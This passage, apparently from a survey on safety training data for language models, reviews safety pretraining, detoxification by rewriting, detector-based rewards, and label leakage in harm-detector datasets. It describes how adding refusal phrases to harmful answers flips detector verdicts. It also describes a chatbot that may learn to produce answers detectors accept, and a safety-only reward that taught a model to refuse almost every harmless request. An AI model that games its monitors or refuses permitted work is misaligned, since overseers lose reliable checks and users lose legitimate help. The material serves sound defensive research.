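After safety training, all three models looked safe, but the math problems undid most of the effect in the ordinary model. The paper describes the safety-pretrained models' increase as marginal, but a rise from 0.7% to 23.0% seems larger than that. These models still ended up considerably safer than the ordinary one.

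The team also added the components one at a time and measured attack success after math training:

| Pretraining text | Attack success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% | −2.1 |
| Plus harm tags and SafeBeam | 8.3% | −14.7 |

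Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but their chart shows it brought the smallest. (Their text gives 20.0% for that step instead of 23.0%, which would still make it the smallest.) Nearly half of the total improvement came from the harm tags with SafeBeam. SafeBeam works only while the model is running, so anyone who downloads the model can switch it off. Adding the components in a different order might also change how much each one contributes.

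The changes had little effect on general ability. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 42.8% with raw text, 42.7% with only the safest pages, and 42.9% with rewriting, refusals and moral education. However, testing models this small is a weak way to detect lost knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, all versions scored between 27% and 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

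In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), an overlapping team (Sam, Goyal and colleagues) later studied when to introduce these changes. They added the rewritten and refusal data at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of it, or never. Models trained only on safe pages before getting this data. With ordinary text generation, the models that got it at 20% or 60% were the safest after pretraining, and the model that never got it was the least safe. SafeBeam worked best when the model got the data from the start, probably because it had longer to learn what the harm tag means.

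### Rewriting a whole corpus

In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested rewriting on much more toxic material. They used 100,000 pairs of messages and replies from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist and sexist posts. They instructed Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite the pairs, removing the toxic content and keeping the rest. The average toxicity score from Perspective API fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that Gemini wrote from scratch.

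Rewriting real messages also preserved their variety. The rewritten messages had about as few word pairs in common as the originals, while the conversations written from scratch had roughly three times as many.

Gemini also turned facts in the messages into quiz questions to test whether useful facts survived the rewriting. A small model trained on the rewritten messages answered 92% of 5,000 questions correctly, more than before training. But the same prompt produced both the rewrites and the questions, so Gemini could omit a fact from both without lowering the score.

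Rewriting a corpus with a model as large as the one in training takes up to a third as much computing as the training run, because training on a token takes about three times as much computing as running a model of the same size over it. Developers can reuse the rewritten text for later models, and smaller rewriters may be enough. On the related task of removing personal information, a small Gemini model trained on 10,000 examples outperformed the large one.

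Jiang and colleagues' toxicity scores are for the data, not for a model trained on it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, measured both. They started with a hate-speech dataset and kept the parts about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. A small language model learned to imitate this text, and a larger one rewrote it. At each step, the method compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. If δ is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, the strength of the correction is

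α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

This is 0 when the models agree and approaches 1 as they diverge. The method then lowers the rewriter's score s for the tokens that the hate-speech model favors most strongly by comparison:

new s = s − α · |s_toxic|

Here s_toxic is the hate-speech model's score for the same token. A larger α also affects more tokens. The team generated several rewrites of each text and kept the one that best combined low toxicity with similarity to the original.

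They fine-tuned four language models on the rewritten text, then had each model continue statements from ToxiGen 25 times each. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, before and after fine-tuning. The disability column tests a category of harm that was absent from the rewriting data.

| Model | Toxic: four covered categories | Toxic: disability | MMLU accuracy |
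|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 54% → 18% | 40% → 19% | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 59% → 16% | 55% → 18% | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 79% → 16% | 84% → 19% | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 59% → 13% | 56% → 15% | 39.3% → 35.1% |

Toxicity fell almost as much for disability as for the covered categories. However, hatred of different groups often takes similar forms, so the result may not extend to other kinds of harm, such as fraud. Lowering the scores of toxic tokens was the most important part of the method. With rewriting instructions alone, GPT2-XL's toxicity rate fell only from 54% to 48%.

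The improvement in safety came with worse writing. GPT2-XL's continuations contained about half as many distinct word pairs, relative to their length, as before. LLaMA2-7B's text became much less predictable to a language model used to measure fluency. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger detoxification can make outputs more conservative and formulaic. They used the same detector, Detoxify, to choose the rewrites and to score the trained models, so any toxicity that Detoxify misses could pass through the rewriting stage and go uncounted in the results. They also fine-tuned models already pretrained on ordinary web text, so the experiment does not show what would happen if developers detoxified the pretraining corpus itself.

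Small models make that experiment affordable. BabyLM is a research competition in which teams train language models on at most 100 million words, roughly the amount a child might hear. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that 3.39% of the sentences in its training corpus were toxic or hateful. The researchers compared three changes to the corpus:

- **Rewriting the toxic sentences** with a large Llama model slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little. The researchers suggest that the rewrites may have introduced Llama's own style and biases.
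- **Dropping the toxic sentences** reduced bias significantly and slightly lowered performance.
- **Dropping the same number of harmless sentences** lowered performance by a similar amount without the same reduction in bias.

The third change, a control, indicates that the reduction in bias came from removing toxic text and not just from shrinking the corpus. Filtering worked better than rewriting here, unlike in *Safety Pretraining*, but the two studies measured different things. A model can express fewer prejudices and still comply with harmful requests. The competition's organizers have since adopted a detoxified corpus. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues explain that models trained on the old one could produce hate speech.

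### Using a detector as the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses a detector as the scoring system. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot that can either answer directly or reason in writing first, on harmful prompts from a collection of jailbreaks. They generated eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because these gave the model nothing to learn from.

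The first reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. It gave the model no reason to be helpful. The second reward also used a score H from a separate model that rates helpfulness:

- If the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, the reward is the lower of −10 and H.
- If the answer is a refusal, the reward is the lower of −5 and H.
- Otherwise, the reward is H.

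A refusal therefore usually scores better than a harmful answer but worse than a safe, helpful one. The team tested the results on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. To avoid rewarding a model for merely learning to satisfy Qwen3Guard, they used two other judges, a much larger Qwen model and the WildGuard detector. These are the results without written reasoning:

| Measure | Before training | Safety reward only | Combined reward |
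|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, according to the larger Qwen model | 47.5% | 99.7% | 86.5% |
| Safe answers, according to WildGuard | 64.7% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Refusals | 12.9% | 96.6% | 5.3% |
| Wins in a test of general helpfulness | 9.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

With the safety reward alone, the model learned to refuse almost everything. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, the model answered only about 75 of them, so it refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones. The combined reward avoided this and slightly improved general helpfulness. With this reward, the model also refused less often than before training, presumably because it learned to answer harmful requests with safe advice.

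The combined reward made the model somewhat less capable. When the model reasoned in writing, its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

The evidence on safety is also less clear than the WildGuard score suggests. Before training, the larger Qwen model judged about 1.5 times as many of the chatbot's answers unsafe as WildGuard did. After training with the combined reward, it judged about seven times as many unsafe (13.5% compared with 1.9%). One possible explanation is that the chatbot learned to write answers that detectors accept but a more capable judge recognizes as harmful. Another is that the larger model is stricter about borderline answers, which could make up a bigger share of the unsafe ones after training. Human ratings of the disputed answers would help settle the question.

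### What filtering removes

Critics of filtering argue that it removes valuable text along with the harmful. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports that two 2021 studies, by Xu and colleagues and by Welbl and colleagues, found that detoxifying training data marginalized dialects and mentions of minority groups. One likely cause is detectors' bias against African American English, which Sap and colleagues found and *How AI Fails* (2025) also demonstrates.

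*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* provides newer evidence from seven filters and detectors. The table shows how often four of them flagged sentences that mention different groups.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
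| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

The rates are high partly because the researchers calculated them on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. Not all of the differences between groups are errors. On the web, pornography may account for a larger share of the sentences that mention transgender people or women, and a filter for sexual content is supposed to flag it. For Central Americans, the list of sexual words flagged 99.3% of sentences, while a general toxicity filter flagged 8.1% of the same ones. This gap may come from a small number of similar adult pages.

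Human judgments suggest that many of the flags were nonetheless unnecessary. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those flagged by filters and 91.3% of those flagged by chat detectors. One filter had flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts. But there were only two annotators, their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.46), and the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the percentages are not estimates of how much filtered web text is harmless.

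Another objection to filtering is that a model needs some knowledge of harm to recognize it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. Filtering also made them generalize less well to other tasks.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of toxic text from 4chan, up to 25% of the mix. As the toxic share rose, the models wrote more toxic text but also got better at detecting toxicity. A moderate amount of 4chan text also improved their general ability.

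The researchers suggest a mechanism. A language model represents concepts as directions in a space of numbers, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. The result is 0 if a concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. If the same is true of toxicity, developers can suppress it in a model that has seen plenty of toxic text without disturbing much else.

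Li and colleagues tried this by shifting the models' internal activity away from the toxicity direction while the models generated text. With a strong shift, adding some 4chan text to the training data made the output less toxic than adding none, but adding too much made it more toxic again. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity improved at recognizing toxicity by an average of only about one percentage point after training with 4chan text. The approach also depends on keeping the correction in place, since without it a model trained with 4chan text is more toxic than one trained on clean text alone.

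### Ways to reduce the losses

One response is to filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. For the largest models, reaching a given level of medical ability took about 7,000 times as much compute with filtering as without it. The researchers could still train the filtered models to behave as intended on medical requests, which is evidence against the claim that a model must study a harmful subject in depth before it can learn to handle it. Token filtering may be harder to apply to toxicity, because medicine has a distinctive vocabulary, while the same word can be an insult in one sentence and harmless in another.

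Rewriting can also keep information that filtering would lose, though the evidence is mixed. In Sam and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with rewritten and refusal data from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe pages. In *Safety Pretraining*, however, the safe-only model did slightly better on the same test, 34.6% against 33.3%. Rewriting doesn't necessarily preserve dialect, because a rewriter that turns an African American English post into standard English removes the dialect as completely as a filter would.

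Other developers add desirable text without removing anything. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic examples of AI systems behaving well improved a model's later behavior and only marginally affected its general abilities.

Some losses blamed on toxicity filters may come from other filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025) compared how well a language model predicted sentences containing queer slang with the scores that its training-text filters gave those sentences. The model's performance was significantly related to the quality scores but not to the toxicity scores. The filters for "low-quality" text may therefore have removed more of the slang than the toxicity filters did, in which case a better harm detector would not restore it.

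### How a detector's errors reach the model

When developers filter training data with a detector, the detector's errors change the text the model is trained on. Missed harm stays in the corpus, and false alarms remove harmless text. If false alarms are more common for text about one group, that text becomes a smaller share of the corpus. In the *Epistemic Injustice* audit, Qwen3Guard would keep 31.7% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 56.4% of those that mention cisgender people. Filtering these sentences with it would therefore cut the ratio of transgender to cisgender mentions by about 44%.

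Combining detectors changes the balance of errors. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of harmful pages and flag 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If a page is flagged whenever either detector flags it, which is the effect of taking the higher of two scores, missed harm falls to 4% but false alarms nearly double:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%

In *Safety Pretraining*, a false alarm could also produce misleading training examples. One model that Maini and colleagues considered for scoring web pages gave a score of 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "self-harm and potential radiation exposure". They rejected it because it often overestimated harm. If their final detector made the same mistake, the pipeline would turn the article into a dialogue containing a harmful request and a refusal. A language model trained on that dialogue could then learn to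 refuse questions about a harmless subject.

Jiang and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in their work on personal information. They trained models on descriptions of invented companies, in which the current chief executive's name was public and the next one's was private. A commercial detector removed all the names, and the model trained on its output could answer no questions about either. A model trained on Gemini's rewrites of the descriptions answered 25% of the public questions and none of the private ones. A model trained on the original text answered 32% of the public questions and 26% of the private ones.

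A detector's errors can do more damage when it supplies a reward than when it filters training data. A filter that misses 2% of harmful documents leaves those documents in the corpus, and the model learns from them in proportion to their number. In reinforcement learning, if the detector gives a high reward to a certain style of harmful answer, training makes that style more common, so an error that was rare in the original answers can become frequent. The detector's missed-harm rate on a fixed test set therefore can't show how many harmful answers it will miss after a model has trained against it. Developers have to measure the rate again on the trained model's answers, using a judge that played no part in the reward.

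## Label leakage, or how a dataset gives away its own answers

Label leakage occurs when a dataset reveals its labels in ways that let a harm detector score well on a test without judging harm. This can happen in two ways. The texts can contain cues, such as a format or a stock phrase, that go with one label in the data but don't make a text harmful or harmless. The training data can also overlap with the test data, so that the detector was trained on some of the test items and their labels.

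A shortcut is a cue that a trained model relies on. This problem predates chatbots. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes it in image recognition and language systems, where a model's decisions may come to depend entirely on a shortcut.

Suppose a developer takes 1,000 harmful texts from a collection of attacks on chatbots and 1,000 harmless ones from an archive of office email. The developer shuffles them, trains a detector on 1,600 and tests it on the other 400. The detector could learn only that email is harmless and everything else is harmful, and it would still score 100% because the test texts come from the same two sources.

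The developer then uses the detector to protect an email assistant. Of the next 400 emails, 200 contain instructions meant to trick the assistant into leaking data. The detector labels all 400 harmless, so its accuracy falls to 50% and its missed-harm rate is 100%. Testing on more items from the two original sources would not have exposed the problem.

### Refusals as a cue

*When Refusal Looks Safe* reports a cue of this kind in two datasets that developers use to train detectors of harmful answers. One is WildGuardMix. The other is GR-Train, the training set of the GuardReasoner detectors, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The researchers counted the labels on answers to harmful prompts:

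| Answer | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refuses | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Complies | Harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Complies | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |
| Total | | 21,286 | 43,074 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix are labeled "harmless". A rule that labels every refusal harmless and every other answer harmful would be right for 89% of these WildGuardMix answers and 93% of those in GR-Train, without using any information about weapons, fraud or self-harm.

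The labels may all be correct. The imbalance arises because datasets commonly take harmless answers from models with safety training and harmful ones from models without it. Both kinds of model rarely write answers that contain both a refusal and harmful content, so the dataset has very few of them.

To test whether detectors had learned the cue, the researchers added refusal phrases to harmful test answers without changing anything else, and counted how often the verdict switched from harmful to harmless. They repeated the test with control sentences that express no refusal. In the detector trained on WildGuardMix, at least one of three refusal phrases switched the verdict for 37.72% of the harmful answers, compared with 0.71% for the controls. The detector had already missed about a third of the harmful answers in their original form, so it caught fewer than 30% no matter which of the three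 phrases was added.

| Training data | F1 on unaltered answers | Switched by refusal phrases | Switched by control text |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 75.9% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GR-Train (small detector) | 78.4% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GR-Train (larger detector) | 79.3% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 74.0% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Reasoning data derived from Aegis 2.0 | 73.4% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

The ordinary F1 scores don't show this. The detector trained on WildGuardMix scored slightly higher than the two trained on Aegis data, although the refusal phrases affected it about seven times as often. The unaltered answers came from WildGuardMix's test set, where the cue usually indicates the correct label.

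Aegis 2.0 added 5,200 safe answers generated with Google's Gemma 2 model. Some refuse directly, while others offer different help, explain the danger or change the subject. Because many contain no refusal phrase, a detector trained on them has to learn other signs of harmlessness. That probably explains some of the detector's advantage, but the five detectors also differ in underlying models and training methods. A cleaner experiment would train the same detector with and without the 5,200 answers.

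Adding more safe answers doesn't fully fix the leakage, because every refusal in the dataset may still be labeled harmless. The dataset also needs harmful answers that include a refusal. GR-Train has 114 of these, 0.6% of its refusals, but detectors trained on it were still clearly affected, so such a small share is probably not enough.

The researchers found the same weakness, usually milder, in detectors whose makers have not disclosed their training data. For the largest Qwen3Guard model, refusal phrases switched 6.0% of verdicts, compared with 3.9% for control text. The researchers could also reduce the weakness in finished detectors by disabling a small share of the internal components, though this requires finding the cue first. Across seven detectors, disabling them cut the average rate of switched verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4% and lowered F1 by 0.3 points.

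### Keywords, tools and writing styles

Single words can give away the label, as refusals do. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives the examples "exploit" and "vulnerability", which are common in safety datasets but also appear in ordinary questions from programmers. The paper attributes the problem to training, which adjusts the model at each step to reduce its errors. A keyword is much easier to learn than a user's intent, and once the keyword gives the right label for most examples, few errors remain from which the model could learn to recognize intent.

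A detector that depends on keywords misses harmful text that avoids them and flags harmless text that contains them. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports both failures in models trained to resist attacks, which missed 73% to 86% of attacks that lacked the usual cues and rejected 25% to 71% of harmless content.

Writing style can reveal the label if different language models write the harmful and harmless examples. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes a small detector for Russian and English. For 600 of its training examples, which continue role-play conversations, an "uncensored" model with 9 billion parameters wrote the harmful replies and an ordinary model with 1.7 billion wrote the harmless ones. A detector could label these correctly based on their fluency. The team avoided this problem in a larger set of 4,700 synthetic examples by having one model write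 both kinds.

The 600 examples are about 0.1% of the training data, so they can't have affected the detector much. The risk is greater in datasets where most harmful answers come from one group of models and most harmless answers from another, the practice that produced the refusal cue. Unlike a stock phrase, a style is hard to find by counting words.

Datasets for AI agents, which act through software tools, have their own cues that give away the labels. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, looked for these cues using deliberately crude rules. One dataset, AgentDojo-Traj, contains 1,220 agent actions, of which 352 are unsafe. Their rule uses only the name of the tool, and gives each new action whichever label, safe or unsafe, is more common for that tool in the training examples.

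This lookup table reached an F1 of 0.901, because 40 of the 51 tools had the same label every time they appeared. The dataset covers four domains, and few tools appear in more than one. When the researchers built the table from three domains and tested it on the fourth, its F1 fell to 0.495, compared with about 0.45 for labelling every action unsafe.

In a second dataset, LinuxArena, the average length of an agent's commands was enough to separate most attacks from honest work. In 91% of random pairings of an attack with an honest session, the attack has the shorter commands. In a third, AgentHarm-Traj, every record from one source file is unsafe and every record from the other is safe.

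Such findings don't prove that a detector uses the cue. Nor do they prove that the cue is irrelevant to harm, since a tool that deletes files is more dangerous than one that reads the calendar. Demirkiran and Ernstberger therefore treat a crude rule's success as a reason to check whether a detector's decisions correlate with the cue and whether they change when someone edits only the cue. The refusal-phrase test is a check of the second kind, which is more convincing than a correlation if the edit doesn't change how harmful the text is.

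### Holding out a whole dataset

Testing for one cue at a time can find only the cues that somebody has thought of. A broader method is to test the detector on a dataset that contributed nothing to its training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The texts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text. The detector was a simple classifier whose input was the internal activity of a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as it processed each text.

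The usual test is five-fold cross-validation. The researcher mixes all the texts, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every dataset then contributes to both training and testing. The alternative, leave-one-dataset-out testing, trains on all the datasets except one and tests on the one left out. For dataset Dᵢ, the score is

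LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on all datasets except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

where f is the detector and the metric can be any measure of performance. The researcher repeats this for every dataset, which requires as many training runs as there are datasets.

Fomin's main metric was the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.996 under the usual cross-validation, which means the detector ranked 0.4% of pairs wrongly. In a stricter test that held out whole datasets, the AUC fell to 0.912, or 8.8% of pairs ranked wrongly. With three other underlying models, the AUC fell by between 8.0 and 16.5 points from the first test to the second.

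The datasets were easy to tell apart. A second classifier, trained to name the dataset a text came from, was right 96.6% of the time when it read a processed form of the model's activity, and 89.1% of the time when it read the same raw activity as the harm detector. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

Knowing which dataset a text came from is often enough to know its label. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 17 remained. Six contain only malicious texts and five contain only harmless ones, and these eleven supply 61% of all the texts. By the published counts, a rule that identified every text's source correctly and always gave that source's more common label would be right about 90% of the time.

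One of the harmless datasets is email from the energy company Enron. The detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron test emails as harmful when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. One likely reason is that much of the remaining email in the training data consisted of attacks, including nearly 10,000 from a competition in hiding malicious instructions in emails. Without the Enron emails, an email format may have become a sign of harm instead of harmlessness.

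Shortcuts may not account for the whole drop in performance. A held-out dataset can also contain unfamiliar attacks, which would be harder to detect even for a detector that used no shortcuts. Accuracy fell by 12.5 points even on five datasets that contain a real mixture of labels. When Fomin disabled 14 features that looked like shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, possibly because other features carried the same information. He does not claim that shortcuts cause the drop.

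Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight, balancing the labels, and penalizing the detector during training for revealing the source. Their effects on overall held-out performance ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the model's activity that best distinguished the datasets. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so those 16 must also have carried information about harm. Removing them raised accuracy by 21 points on one email-attack dataset but lowered it by 34 on a dataset of attacks through software tools. Simply erasing information about the source is therefore unlikely to work.

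Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still be too easy if the training data includes a dataset similar to the held-out one. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, are both lists of harmful requests. The detector's accuracy on the two was 71.1% when Fomin held them out one at a time and 44.6% when he held them out together. Holding out a dataset also doesn't remove copies of its texts from the other datasets. About 10.5% of the texts in Fomin's collection, all of them harmless, had an exact duplicate in another dataset.

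### How test items get into training data

Safety datasets such as WildGuardMix and GuardZoo contain a lot of material from other safety datasets, so a developer can train on one and test on another without noticing that both contain the same older material.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) checked a safety training corpus against three sets of harmful test prompts. It found 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts in the corpus, 185 of them word for word, but only 2 of 520 from AdvBench and 3 of 200 from XSTest. The paper then reported BeaverTails results only for the prompts that did not overlap.

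Overlap between training and test data can also distort comparisons between detectors. Oblakov and colleagues tested 15 detectors on prompts from Aegis 2.0. An Nvidia detector had the highest F1, 0.87, but its training data derive partly from Aegis 2.0 and overlap with that dataset's test portion. Several other detectors scored 0.86, so a small advantage from familiar prompts could have put it first.

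Splitting a dataset carelessly makes its training and test sets overlap. BeaverTails, for example, has about six answers to each prompt. If a developer put a random 10% of its prompt-answer pairs into the test set, almost every test pair would share its prompt with a training pair. With six answers to a prompt, the chance that the other five also landed in the test set would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The developer can prevent this by keeping all answers to a prompt in the same set.

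A detector built on a language model may have seen test items even earlier, during pretraining. According to *Gate AI* (2026), the models underlying modern detectors have almost certainly seen the best-known public prompt-injection datasets, because these are so widely available online. Direct evidence exists for other kinds of tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few questions from a public test and let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in the programming test HumanEval, with their reference solutions, while DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

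These were general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, so the figures don't apply directly to safety datasets. Pretraining on a harmful prompt alone also reveals less about the answer than pretraining on the prompt with its label. But public datasets usually store prompts and labels together, and a developer who starts from someone else's base model rarely has the pretraining text to check.

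### What overlap checks can find

The most common check counts how many runs of, say, three consecutive words in a test item also occur in a training item. The invented prompt "Write something nasty to my flatmate, who never washes up" has ten words, so it contains eight three-word runs. The table compares it with four possible training items.

| Training item | Shared three-word runs | Shared ten-word runs |
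|---|---|---|
| The identical prompt | 8 of 8 | 1 of 1 |
| Write something nasty to my brother, who never washes up | 5 of 8 | 0 of 1 |
| Draft a cruel message to my roommate about the dirty dishes | 0 of 8 | 0 of 1 |
| The prompt in German | 0 of 8 | 0 of 1 |

All four training items would help a detector with the test prompt, but the ten-word check finds only the first. Checking for shorter runs of matching words finds more, but it also flags many accidental matches between texts on the same subject. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) makes the related point that deleting exact duplicates leaves reworded test questions in place.

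The longer the runs of shared words a leakage check looks for, the more overlap it can miss. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no runs of 10 or 13 words shared between their training and test data. But they had used GPT-5.4 to rewrite tasks from existing safety datasets before training on them. Rewriting breaks up long runs of words even when the task stays the same, so the result rules out verbatim copies but not reworded ones.

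Oblakov and colleagues openly describe how overlap between training and test data got past their filter. They first compared new training items with their own test sets using four-character runs, but this removed over 90% of the candidates, so they switched to three-word runs. The stage that supplied most of the final data removed only exact copies of whole messages and marked near matches for later review. A scan of the finished training set showed that 21.3% of the 1,964 Aegis 2.0 test prompts overlapped with it, although Aegis 2.0 was one of the sets the filter was supposed to protect.

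The same audit shows how such a scan can miss leakage between languages. The team tested the detector on 4,417 Russian prompt injections and on the same items in English. The scan found at least 27.1% of the Russian items in the training data but only 0.07% of the English ones. A multilingual detector may well benefit in English from what it learned in Russian, and a scan that compares words can't detect that.

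Embeddings, the lists of numbers also used to compare rewrites with their originals, can find paraphrases and some translations. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used them to check the training data for a detector of unsafe agent actions, by finding the most similar training item for each test item. At least 99.7% of the test instructions had no training instruction with a similarity of 0.90 or more, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. The tool descriptions were more alike, and in one test set about a quarter of them had a match at that level.

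High similarity doesn't always mean leakage. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) warns that texts about computer security have similar embeddings by default, which can inflate estimates of overlap. A question about making a bomb may also have an embedding close to that of a news report about one. The cut-off of 0.90 is a choice, and a different embedding model would give different numbers.

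### Measuring the effect of overlap

The easiest way to estimate how much overlap raised a score is to remove the overlapping test items and calculate the score again. When Oblakov and colleagues removed 199 exact matches from the Aegis 2.0 prompts, F1 barely changed, from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Under their strictest rule, which removed about a fifth of the prompts, F1 was 0.809. The detector did almost as well on the prompts without a match.

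This method works only if removing items can noticeably change the score. On the Russian prompt injections, the detector missed 4 of 4,417, so recall stayed near 99.9% whatever the team removed. The remaining items might also be paraphrases of training items, in which case removing the others would make no difference. Oblakov and colleagues therefore decline to treat that recall as independent evidence of how the detector handles new attacks.

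Retraining is a stronger test because it removes the suspicious material from the training data. Zheng and colleagues dropped 186 of 3,000 training examples because their tools closely resembled those in the test sets, then trained a second detector on the rest. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 79.2% to 80.9%. Accuracy on individual tests rose or fell by two to three points, which may be ordinary variation between training runs. Similar tools do not seem to explain the detector's performance. The same experiment would take far more compute for a detector with a million training examples.

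### Matched pairs and mixed sources

The most direct way to keep a cue from giving away the label is to include it in examples with both labels. Qwen3Guard does this for wording, with paired prompts about bombs and cakes. Zheng and colleagues do it for agents. Their system generates a series of actions that leads to an unsafe one, keeps everything before the unsafe action, and writes two safe continuations. The agent refuses in one, and in the other it recognizes the danger and finishes the task safely. A separate harmless example uses the same tools, so a tool's name no longer predicts the label. One language model writes all the versions, so the label can't be inferred from who wrote them.

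Pairing controls only for what the two versions share. The refusing continuation is always safe, so a detector trained on it alone could learn that refusals are safe, the same cue found in WildGuardMix. The continuation that finishes the task helps prevent this, as the varied safe answers do in Aegis 2.0. Looser pairs can introduce more new cues. Oblakov and colleagues matched harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject, such as "fascism" with "history of fascism", so a detector could learn that the word "history" means safe.

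The same team disguised both harmful and harmless texts, for example with swapped letters or random symbols, so that a disguise would not by itself indicate harm. This only partly worked, since the false-alarm rate on a set of harmless requests rose from 5.3% to 13.9% when the requests were disguised. Disguised text is harder to read, so some of the increase may come from the model misreading it rather than from having learned to treat a disguise as a sign of harm.

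Matched pairs also make overlap harder to remove. A good pair consists of two nearly identical texts, which is what an overlap filter detects. Oblakov and colleagues gave up a stricter filter because it deleted too many of their harmless counterparts. Developers can avoid some of this conflict by assigning each whole pair to either the training set or the test set before filtering.

Mixing sources addresses leakage across the whole dataset. Whether each source supplies both labels matters more than the number of sources. Fomin used 18 datasets, and most of the labels could still be guessed from the source. In the email example, the developer would need malicious emails as well as harmless prompts written in the style of chatbot attacks. One simple check is to guess every item's label from its source alone. These guesses are right every time in AgentHarm-Traj, but would be right only 50% of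 the time if half the items from every source were harmful.

Mixing does not cover cues that nobody has noticed, so developers also need test data that played no part in building the detector. A team can fit its detector to a test without copying any test items, by repeatedly choosing the version that scores best. Oblakov and colleagues used three of their test sets to choose between versions and kept a fourth untouched until the detector was final.

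On that fourth set, the detector flagged 40 of 71 safe answers, a false-alarm rate of 56.3%, compared with 4.3% and 19.3% for answers in two of the earlier sets. The new answers were replies to jailbreak attempts, written in character but without harmful content, a type the team suspects was unfamiliar to the detector. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 67%, but even 45% is more than twice the higher of the two earlier rates.

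## How training data cause over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it rejects a harmless request, such as the earlier question about how to kill a Python process, because the request looks harmful. This often happens because the model has learned a shortcut, treating a word or topic as a sign of harm because it appears in the training data only beside harmful labels or refusals.

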